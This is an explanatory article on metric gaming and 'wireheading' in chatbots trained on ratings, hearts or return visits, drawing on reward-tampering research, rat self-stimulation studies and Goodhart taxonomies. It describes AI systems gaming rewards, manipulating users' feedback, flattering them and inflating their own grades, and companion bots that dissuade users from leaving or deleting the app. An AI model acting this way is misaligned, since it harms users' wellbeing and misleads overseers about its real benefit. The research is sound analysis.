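# Metric gaming in AI products that optimise apparent user wellbeing or trust

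## What wireheading is, and how AI products measure their users

Metric gaming in AI products means raising a recorded signal of how users feel about a product, or how much they trust it, without improving what the signal stands for. Chatbot companies record many such signals, including ratings, return visits, emoji reactions and survey answers, and use them to train their systems and decide which version to release. One of three main views is that such a product can "wirehead" its users, much as an electrode in a rat's brain delivers reward without food. A second is that any gap between signal and benefit is the ordinary result of optimising a proxy measure, and that comparing it to wireheading only makes it sound more dramatic. A third is that satisfied users are usually better off, so such gaps are the exception.

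In a simple case, a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening. The person feels better afterwards and rates the chatbot highly, but sees friends less over the following months.

The *underlying condition* is the state of the user that matters, here isolation. The *visible sign* is what the condition normally makes a person feel, say or do, such as feeling low at nine in the evening, complaining to a sister or messaging an old colleague. The *metric* is the number a product team records and tries to raise, here the rating or the number of evenings the person came back. Nobody can measure isolation directly from a chat, so the team uses the metric as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure.

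Here the sign, low mood, has faded and the metric has risen, but the condition has got worse. Losing the low mood may itself do harm if it used to prompt the person to write to the old colleague. The story still leaves room for doubt, because a pleasant evening is worth something and the friends may have been drifting away anyway.

### How user signals get into a chatbot

Developers usually start from a language model that can already hold a conversation and adjust it to human preferences. They show a person two replies to the same message and ask which is better. From many such choices they build a *reward model*, a second model that gives any reply a numerical score, and they fit it so that the replies people chose score above the replies people passed over. The standard form, which bears the names of Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

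$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of replies A and B. If the scores are equal, the chance that people choose A is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. This training uses an estimate of human approval instead of having a person judge each reply.

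The people who choose can be paid annotators or the users themselves. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and those rankings supplied the main reward. The team also built models to predict whether, after a given reply, a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, tap a heart, give a thumbs up or thumbs down, or write a comment. The behavioural data were noisy, and the team ended up using only the predictions of continuation and thumbs up, and only to select training examples.

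That is a more cautious use of user behaviour than the phrase "trained for engagement" suggests. But the team also used behaviour to compare versions on live users. An *A/B test* gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. In seven-day tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch raised engagement over the baseline. The best raised the team's measure of breadth by 8.8% and its measure of depth by 19.4%. The team also checked safety and faithfulness to the character. A seven-day test can show whether people talk to a character more, but not whether a lonely user has stopped calling friends, because the period is too short and a count of chats would not reveal it.

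Another Meta team put users' reactions directly into the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would tap a heart (the "Love" reaction). Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. When a new user's heart ratio on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But this checks one metric against another, and both could rise in a user who was becoming more isolated.

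Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The team then trained three versions, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, and compared them on live users with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
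| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took the rate from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The replies became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are the categories the lonely user's evening chats would fall into. The aggressive version's replies also began to include goodbyes for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. This happened because people often tap a heart to close a good conversation, so messages in the data with "bye" in them were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

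In one of the paper's sample comparisons, a user tells the chatbot that the day is going badly. The baseline reply offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher heart score adds that tough times pass, offers a list of resources, and drops the closing question. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many closing questions as the baseline. The list of resources may be the better answer, but the score is based on hearts, so it is not evidence either way.

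*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people or systems optimise it. Hearts were a reasonable sign of a good conversation before anyone trained on them. Under enough optimisation pressure, the chatbot produced the goodbye without the good conversation before it. The law does not specify a threshold for this, and Han and colleagues found theirs by trying several weights and reading the output. They described hearts as a practical proxy and did not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. Their chatbot's fault was absurd enough to notice, but a warmer tone that leaves a user content and just as isolated would not look like a fault in a transcript.

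The choice of signal also matters. Rewarding hearts favours replies that end the conversation, while rewarding continuation within ten minutes would favour replies that keep the user talking. Neither signal has much to do with whether the user has friends.

OpenAI has trained models on its users' choices on a large scale. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli quotes Wall Street Journal reporting on GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew for flattering users. According to that reporting, the model owed much of its popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Despite that popularity, prerelease versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. This doesn't by itself show that the popularity was undeserved,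 since people want more from a chatbot than science.

### The rats

The word *wireheading* comes from science fiction, in which people run a current into their own brains for pleasure. The fiction has a basis in real experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that electrically stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. According to *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, the discovery began when Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat in an open field brief shocks through an electrode in its brain. He noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had felt the last shock.

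*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the method. A rat in a small box could step on a pedal that sent a current through an electrode in its brain for at most half a second. The pedal brought no other reward. With the current off, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, they pressed it 200 times an hour or more. Electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger and thirst, often produced around 5,000 presses an hour, and one site in the midbrain produced up to 7,000.

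Olds wondered whether this was only a compulsion caused by the cramped box, so he tried mazes. Rats learned a maze for brain stimulation almost as fast as hungry rats learned it for food, and by the fourth day they ran straight to the pedal on the first trial, without any brain stimulation beforehand. In another test, a rat had to cross an electrified grid to get from one pedal to the next, and the experimenters increased the shock until it gave up. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation tolerated much stronger shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without eating.

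Whether the rats became satiated depended on where the electrode was placed. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down a lot once they had the pedal all day. One with an electrode in the septal area, the region in the title of the 1954 paper, went from 1,000 presses in one hour to 1,000 in 24 hours. People writing about AI often give a more extreme account. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes some of the rats pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. The 48-hour record that Olds published is less extreme, although he did write that animals with hypothalamic electrodes kept pressing for as long as they physically could.

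The stimulation a hungry rat gets from pressing the pedal does nothing to meet its need for food. Olds wrote in 1956 that such a rat often ignored food within reach (quoted in Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015, *Pleasure systems in the brain*). In the terms of the chatbot example, the rat scored very well on its metric while it still needed food.

### Wanting without liking

Most of the sites Olds called "pleasure centers" probably produced *wanting*, the drive to seek an experience again, rather than *liking*, the pleasure it gives. The two usually occur together and are hard to tell apart in an animal.

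Rats, like newborn babies, make recognisable faces at tastes. They lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter. In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used these faces to test whether stimulating the hypothalamus makes rats eat because food becomes more pleasant. The stimulated rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but they did not lick their lips any more than usual at a sweet taste. If anything, they gaped more. Findings on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, are consistent with this result. Stimulation at these sites tends to release dopamine, yet Berridge and Kringelbach report that rats with about 1% of their normal dopamine still make ordinary faces of pleasure at sugar.

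They admit that the current might feel good in itself even if it does nothing for the taste of food. A rat cannot report whether it does, but a few human patients can. The best known is B-19, a young man in whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes to treat depression and to try to change his sexual orientation, an attempt now recognised as unethical. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed his button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure and warmth, but Berridge and Kringelbach re-examined the case and found no quotation in which B-19 himself called the stimulation pleasant. It made him want to have sex and to press the button, but it never replaced sex.

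Another patient's life did resemble the wirehead's. In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, who came to stimulate herself compulsively. At worst she did it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report, which describes how she tampered with the device to get more current, begged for limits on her access to it, and then demanded it back. She had erotic sensations, but the compulsive use also came with attacks of anxiety. An early report on two other patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

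More recent patients have shown similar but less dramatic effects. When doctors switched on electrodes in one man's nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, he noticed no change but remarked that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and meant to go. He went the next day. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews parallel evidence from drug research, in which cocaine users under some conditions worked for doses too small for them to feel.

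The human evidence comes from a few very ill people with electrodes in different parts of the brain, and much of it consists of doctors' descriptions. It supports the claim that most of these electrodes were not very pleasant better than the claim that no electrode gives pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach leave open whether any electrode does, but they have no doubt that some stimulation relieves pain or distress.

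The distinction between wanting and liking separates product metrics that teams tend to lump together. Return visits are evidence of wanting, while ratings and reported mood come closer to measuring liking. Someone who opens the app every evening may have stopped enjoying it months ago. The lonely person in the example does feel better afterwards, so this doesn't appear to be a case of wanting without liking. The problem, if there is one, is that the person becomes more isolated while wanting and liking are both high.

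### Two uses of the word in AI

AI writers use "wireheading" for two different failures. One is a system that seizes its own reward signal. AISafety.info illustrates this with an imagined counter inside the system's head that records how satisfied it is. Something reaches in and turns the counter up while the system's goals in the world stay unmet. Researchers also use the overlapping term "reward tampering". A system that turned up its counter and then did nothing might be harmless, but a powerful one might try to stop people from turning the counter back down.

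In the other failure, a system whose goal is to make people happy acts directly on their brains, for instance by pumping them full of heroin. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading*, a wiki entry from the LessWrong forum, uses the word more broadly, for any method of producing "counterfeit utility", a good feeling that fails to realise what people value. Its examples include cigarettes and gambling. Citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, it explains that a badly designed system might wirehead people because exploiting the weak points in how they register value is much easier than giving them what they value.

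Under the broad definition, a chatbot that makes lonely evenings pleasant can count as wireheading, but only if one has already decided that the pleasure is counterfeit. A strict hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter, would not call even the pleasure of heroin counterfeit.

In principle, either failure can happen without the other. A system can take control of its own reward signal and leave everyone around it miserable, or drug its users while its reward signal works as designed. Training on heart and thumbs ratings links the two failures closely, because the user's approval is then both a feeling and the training signal.

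## The view that these products wirehead their users

When a company trains a chatbot on approval, it measures the chatbot's success by how users feel. People who call such products wireheading argue that a chatbot can change those feelings directly, as electric current did in Olds's rats, and that training will favour this wherever it is easier than helping. Their argument depends on what counts as changing a measure directly, which AI safety researchers have worked out in some detail.

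Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess. It could close its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque. They called this *reward hacking*, meaning that a system earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. They used *wireheading* for the special case in which a system tampers with whatever computes its reward. They were particularly worried about cases where a person is part of that process, since the system then has an incentive to coerce or harm the person. They also pointed out that nobody has time to inspect the office for hours after every attempt, so developers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess under a rug.

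### Where a system can tamper

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divided reward hacking into two kinds. In *reward gaming*, a system exploits a mistake in how designers specified the reward. In *reward tampering*, it changes the process that computes the reward.

A system can wirehead by changing its reward function, the rule that converts outcomes into points. In one of Everitt and Hutter's toy worlds, a system moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, though the designer wants only diamonds. Two tiles on the grid determine whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose a point, and stepping on a tile flips its setting. The system scores highest by making both earn a point and then pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

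A system can also tamper with the input to its reward function, so that a sound function calculates the reward from false information. For example, a self-driving car might discover a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stop driving.

*Feedback tampering* is the kind that matters most for chatbots. Many systems keep learning their reward function from people's judgements, which lets people correct a system that has found a loophole. But the system may prevent people from giving feedback, or manipulate them into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting them. Another version of the grid contains an expert, who wants only diamonds, and a fool, who is happy with rocks as well. A system that accepts whatever feedback it gets will earn the most reward by consulting only the fool. A chatbot might get a similar result by making its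 users easier to please.

Everitt and Hutter look for such incentives by drawing the chains of cause and effect that lead from a system's actions to its reward. The system can have an incentive to influence anything on such a chain, including things its designer never considered. Whether it does so depends on its abilities and training.

### Taking control of a narrow gauge

This division requires knowing which part of a set-up is the reward function. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, wanted a definition that didn't require this. In *Defining AI wireheading*, he imagined an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. The AI is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its own reward counter, threatens the people who decide what the counter receives, rigs every barometer in the world, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling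 the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but Armstrong doesn't count it as a clear case of wireheading, because the pressure really does rise.

Armstrong defines wireheading as manipulating a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards the goal it should measure, so that the channel stops measuring that goal. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. Armstrong accepts that there are borderline cases, since the domes could grow until they merged into one around the whole planet. The definition also depends on what the goal is. An AI that takes over a scoreboard isn't wireheading if a high score is all anyone wants.

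Every case of wireheading is therefore a Goodhart failure, because the agent raises a proxy and neglects the goal behind it, but not every Goodhart failure is wireheading. The carbon dioxide raises a proxy for good weather without interfering with any barometers. Armstrong's everyday example is teaching to the test, in which a school drills its pupils for an exam and their results improve more than their education does. But teachers drill facts and skills anyway, and the school has not taken control of the exam, as it would have if someone had altered the answer sheets.

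Evidence that a chatbot's ratings no longer track its users' welfare is enough to show a Goodhart failure. Showing wireheading also requires evidence that the product took control of the process that produces the ratings.

### Three ways to raise a rating

When a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening, how much company they have affects how they feel that evening, and that feeling affects the rating they give. A product can act on the person's company, the feeling or the rating.

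*Repair* improves the condition that caused the sign, so the sign disappears. The chatbot asks about the old colleague and helps the person write them a message, and two weeks later the person and the colleague have dinner. The person feels better and rates the chatbot highly.

*Soothing* removes a bad feeling without fixing the problem that the feeling signals. For example, a lonely person spends the evening talking to a chatbot that is funny, attentive and never tired. By ten the person feels fine, gives the chatbot five stars and goes to bed without having written to anyone.

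*Recording* changes only what reaches the company's records. For example, the app asks for a rating just after the person has laughed, and never after a dull exchange. This raises the average rating without changing the person's evenings. The out-of-place goodbyes from the chatbot Meta trained on heart reactions also count as recording, to the extent that they drew any hearts.

A little calculus shows why a product team has trouble telling these apart. Let $C$ be how much company the person has, $F$ how good the person feels in the evening, $M$ the rating, and $a$ how much the chatbot does of some new thing, such as offering sympathy. Then for a small change in $a$:

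$$\frac{dM}{da} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial M}{\partial F}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial C}\,\frac{dC}{da}}_{\text{repair}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial M}{\partial F}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}}_{\text{soothing}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}}_{\text{recording}}$$

The team sees only the total on the left, and training on ratings rewards only that total. The repair term can be negative, as when a change leaves the person with less company, and the rating will still rise if the change feels good enough that night.

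On the wireheading view, the user's feelings are the product's sensor, and soothing the user manipulates that sensor, much as a dome around a barometer would change its reading. The example fits Armstrong's definition fairly well. If the goal is for the person to have other people in their life, their mood during one hour of the evening is a narrow measure of it. Once the chatbot can lift that mood whatever happened during the day, the mood is no longer much of an indication of how isolated the person is.

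The low mood was also a signal to the person feeling it. Everitt and Hutter give a similar example, in which people build increasingly realistic virtual reality partly to fool their own reward functions about how interesting their surroundings are. The same soothing conversation can therefore be feedback tampering in relation to the training process and input tampering in relation to the user.

There is reason to expect training to favour soothing users over helping them repair what is wrong. Soothing works within the conversation, so a rating given that night can reflect it. Repair takes weeks and depends on how other people respond, so its results come too late for that rating. If the metric is return visits, repair may even lower it, because a person who is out with friends doesn't open the app.

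More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help either. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that is sent a large reward to signal that something in the world has satisfied people, and has to work out what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that. Ratings have a milder version of this problem, because a high rating is equally consistent with the chatbot having helped the person and with the person having felt good when asked.

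A pleasant evening may be exactly what the person wants. If so, the chatbot is pursuing that goal directly and Armstrong's definition of wireheading doesn't apply. The effects can also extend beyond the evening. Someone who feels better every evening may sleep better and be easier company at work, in which case the chatbot has changed much more than the mood being measured. The charge of wireheading is strongest when the chatbot affects only the evening's mood and the person wanted more than that.

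### Whether users are part of the reward process

Some researchers who worry about the same behaviour think reward tampering is the wrong name for it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that choose the next article or video for a user. Such a system typically computes its reward from clicks and likes, using a formula that stays the same however much the user changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore treat the user as part of the system's environment. A system that changes its user has tampered with how the environment responds to it, but its reward function is intact. They call this *user tampering*.

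They also offer a test for user tampering that would suit chatbots. It compares the behaviour a system has learned with what the same training would have produced if the system's actions could not change users' later preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system is exploiting user tampering.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender showed 30 political articles to each of five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and earned reward when they clicked. Drawing on research into social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans designed partisan users to become more partisan whenever they saw an article from the other side. The recommender exploited every user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which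 they rarely clicked. It could then go back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often.

The simulated users are sets of three probabilities, and they polarise because the researchers designed them to. The simulation is therefore no guide to how easily real people change. It does show that a system can learn, without being instructed to do so, to accept worse results for a while to make its user easier to please.

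The right name for a given chatbot's behaviour depends on how the company computes the reward. If the company counts return visits, the formula is fixed and "user tampering" is more accurate. If it trains a reward model on users' heart reactions or choices between replies, users' judgements shape the reward function. A chatbot that changes how they judge is then tampering with feedback in Everitt and Hutter's sense. Armstrong's definition can cover both cases.

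### Social reward hacking

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, gave the version of this view closest to current products. In what they call *social reward hacking*, an AI uses social cues to change what users want or how they see things, earning short-term reward at the expense of users' long-term psychological wellbeing. The reward might be a longer conversation, a better rating or more personal information.

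Kirk and colleagues give *sycophancy* as one example and regard it as a by-product of training for approval. A sycophantic chatbot flatters users or agrees with them because this pleases them, whether or not they are right. Another example is the use of emotional tactics to stop people from leaving. Chatbots on Replika, a companion app, have dissuaded users from deleting the app. Kirk and colleagues see this as a breach of *corrigibility*, the principle that an AI system should let people modify it or shut it down.

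A product could wirehead its users without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can recognise a scammer and guard against one. The same behaviour would also suit a company that did intend it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that engagement metrics may make sycophancy a lasting trait of companions, whether training algorithms or human designers do the optimising. So the agent that wireheads the user could be the whole loop of model, live tests and product team, rather than the model alone.

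Kirk and colleagues also argue that a long relationship with an AI changes both what users want and how they judge whether they are getting it. A chatbot that lifts a lonely person's mood has changed the measure of their wellbeing. If after a year the person no longer wants company, the chatbot has gone further and changed what counts as success.

The term has since come into wider and looser use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), whose primary author was at OpenAI, describes social reward hacking as exploiting human social cues to raise preference ratings. This description doesn't mention harm to long-term wellbeing, so it could include warmth that raises ratings without harming anyone. Kirk and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires evidence about what happens to users over time.

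Current companion apps clearly try to influence the metric. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they often send emotionally manipulative messages just as a user is about to leave. These messages increase engagement by exploiting curiosity and people's tendency to push back when they feel manipulated. Someone who stays ten more minutes to argue adds that time to the metric without feeling any better, so the tactic is closer to the well-timed rating request than to soothing. The paper leaves the question of lasting psychological harm to future research.

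*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes such tactics as relationship-based deceptive patterns. It found that some users look to AI companions for the closeness people normally get from one another, and that companies are developing ways to make money from this, such as limiting how much a user can talk.

### Models that grade their own work

In a live product, it is hard to tell how a rise in ratings came about. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, built a much simpler setting where they could tell. They use "wireheading" in the strict sense, for a system that tampers with its own reward.

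They start with a proof. Suppose that reward at each step runs from 0 to 1, that honest work earns at most $r$ on average, with $r$ below 1, and that the system can always manipulate the measurement to get the full 1. Each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A system that always manipulates gets $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. A system that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best gets at most $r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. The advantage of manipulating is therefore at least

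$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0$$

Even if honest work earns 0.95 on average, manipulation is the better strategy, however heavily the system discounts future reward. A real chatbot doesn't meet these assumptions, because some users rate flattery poorly. But the proof shows that being good at a job doesn't remove the incentive to cheat if cheating is rewarded more reliably.

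Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the Control condition, the reward was the model's true score. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so differences between their results should come from whether the grade set the reward.

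On the summaries, Llama in the Selfgrade condition soon earned a reward of about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition its true score was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, reached 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition. It was 0.55 even in the Honest condition, where a high grade did not raise the model's reward. More than half of the Selfgrade inflation therefore looks like ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounts for the other 0.37 or so. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and close to zero or negative in the Honest one.

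Models that inflated their own grades sometimes still did the task. Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right while overrating itself. A chatbot could similarly be useful while tampering with its metric.

The collapse in Llama's summaries is less striking than it sounds, because nothing in the Selfgrade condition rewarded a good summary. The experiment also had no users. The model received whatever number it wrote down as its reward, whereas a chatbot can't fill in its own star rating. The experiment therefore tests how a model behaves when it records its own reward, and provides no evidence about whether chatbots soothe their users. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites other controlled experiments in which language models tampered with their rewards, also under artificial conditions.

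Grade inflation was worst on summaries, the most ambiguous task. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity lowers the expected reward from honest effort, so the guaranteed payoff from a high grade becomes more attractive earlier in training. This finding is the most relevant to companionship because it is much harder to judge whether an evening's conversation did a lonely person any good than whether a one-sentence summary is accurate.

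## The view that this is ordinary proxy failure

A product can fail its users without tampering with how it is judged. Suppose a company collects a hundred ready-made replies to a lonely user's message, asks people which one they approve of most, and sends that one. The reply may be poor even though the company did nothing to influence the people who chose it, because approval is an imperfect measure of benefit and the company selected strongly for approval.

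On this view, the general pattern known as *proxy failure* is enough to explain what goes wrong in chatbots. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) notes that researchers in economics, machine learning and ecology have all described versions of this pattern, and calls it an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. They often occur together.

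A *regressional* failure comes from noise. If a rating equals the benefit of a reply plus random error, the highest-rated replies will tend to be both better and luckier than average. A companion app that tests twenty versions and releases the one with the best ratings will usually see those ratings fall after release, because part of that version's score was luck. That version is still probably better than one picked at random. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, suggests that this failure may not be what Goodhart's law is about, since people usually invoke the law when something goes unexpectedly wrong.

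An *extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. A longer conversation is a reasonable sign of a useful one among ordinary users, but it may be a sign of trouble among the heaviest users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may both talk for longer and become romantic. But a team that rewarded length would still be rewarding these conversations, and data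 from ordinary users would not reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI, describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change in behaviour is sharp.

A *causal* failure happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. The needless goodbyes from the chatbot that Meta trained on heart reactions are an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case, in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

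Causal failures also cover the behaviour that proponents of the wireheading view find most troubling. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where someone intervenes on a link between the goal and the metric, as a chatbot does when it soothes a lonely person's mood. They also include cases where someone sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes grades. A well-timed rating request comes close to setting the metric directly. The dispute is therefore over whether wireheading needs a separate explanation.

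An *adversarial* failure involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people who set the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant use a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A companion app could repeat the mistake by paying outside writers for every message their characters receive. A writer who only wants to be paid might then invent a character who reveals half a secret each night, and the message count would become a poor measure of how good the characters are.

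The chatbot itself could also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models it studied as too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, but warns that later models might be able to. A chatbot that manipulated its raters in this way would also be engaged in feedback tampering. The other kinds of failure do not require this ability, and regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone.

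### Picking the best of 100 replies

Selecting on an imperfect measure doesn't always do harm, and this example shows when it does. Suppose the possible replies to a message vary in benefit, $b$, and pleasantness, $p$. Both are normally distributed and measured from the average reply, with a standard deviation of 1 for benefit and 2 for pleasantness. Approval is the sum, $a = b + p$. The company draws 100 replies and sends the one with the highest approval.

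Let $\rho$ be the correlation between benefit and pleasantness. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(b, a) = 1 + 2\rho, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(a) = 5 + 4\rho$$

Among replies with a given approval $a$, the average benefit is $a$ multiplied by $\mathrm{Cov}(b,a)/\mathrm{Var}(a)$. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so

$$E[b \text{ of the winner}] \approx 2.5 \times \frac{1 + 2\rho}{\sqrt{5 + 4\rho}}$$

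| Correlation of benefit and pleasantness | Approval of the winner | Benefit of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +5.6 | +1.1 |
| −0.3 | +4.9 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +4.3 | 0 |
| −0.6 | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| −0.8 | +3.4 | −1.1 |

Approval rises in every row, so the company's dashboard would show a success each time. If benefit and pleasantness are independent, the winner's benefit is 1.1 above the average reply's. Selecting directly on benefit would have raised it by 2.5, so noise removes more than half of the possible improvement, but users are still better off. With a correlation of −0.6, the winner is less beneficial than a reply picked at random.

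Benefit falls only when benefit and approval are negatively correlated. Here that requires $1 + 2\rho < 0$, so the correlation $\rho$ between benefit and pleasantness must be below −0.5. More generally, the threshold is $-\sigma_b/\sigma_p$, where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are the standard deviations of benefit and pleasantness. Selection cannot reduce benefit if replies vary no more in pleasantness than in benefit, but if they vary ten times as much, any correlation below −0.1 is enough for it to do so.

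Choosing from more replies changes the size of the effect but not its direction. With 10,000 replies, the winner's benefit would be about +1.7 if there is no correlation and −0.5 if the correlation is −0.6.

Real replies need not follow bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of the condition. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's preferences.) Let $g$ be any trait of a reply, such as whether it agrees with a user's false belief, and let $U$ be the share of possible replies that score no higher than this one. Picking the best of $N$ replies then changes the average of $g$ by exactly

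$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, U^{N-1})$$

When $N$ is large, $U^{N-1}$ is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring replies, so selection makes agreement more common if agreement is over-represented among those replies. The effect disappears if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because there are then almost no such replies to select.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often this condition holds. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, stronger selection increased agreement with the mistake on those prompts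 and reduced it on the others.

They suspect that the bias will be worse when the person who writes a message also rates the replies, since people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this, but users normally rate replies to their own messages when a product collects ratings from them.

The trade-off between pleasing and helping could simply come from limited length. In a three-sentence reply, a sentence of sympathy takes the place of a sentence of advice. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version that gave hearts the most weight, which is consistent with some trade-off. Trade-offs may also become more common as a product improves, because developers will already have made the changes that both help and please users.

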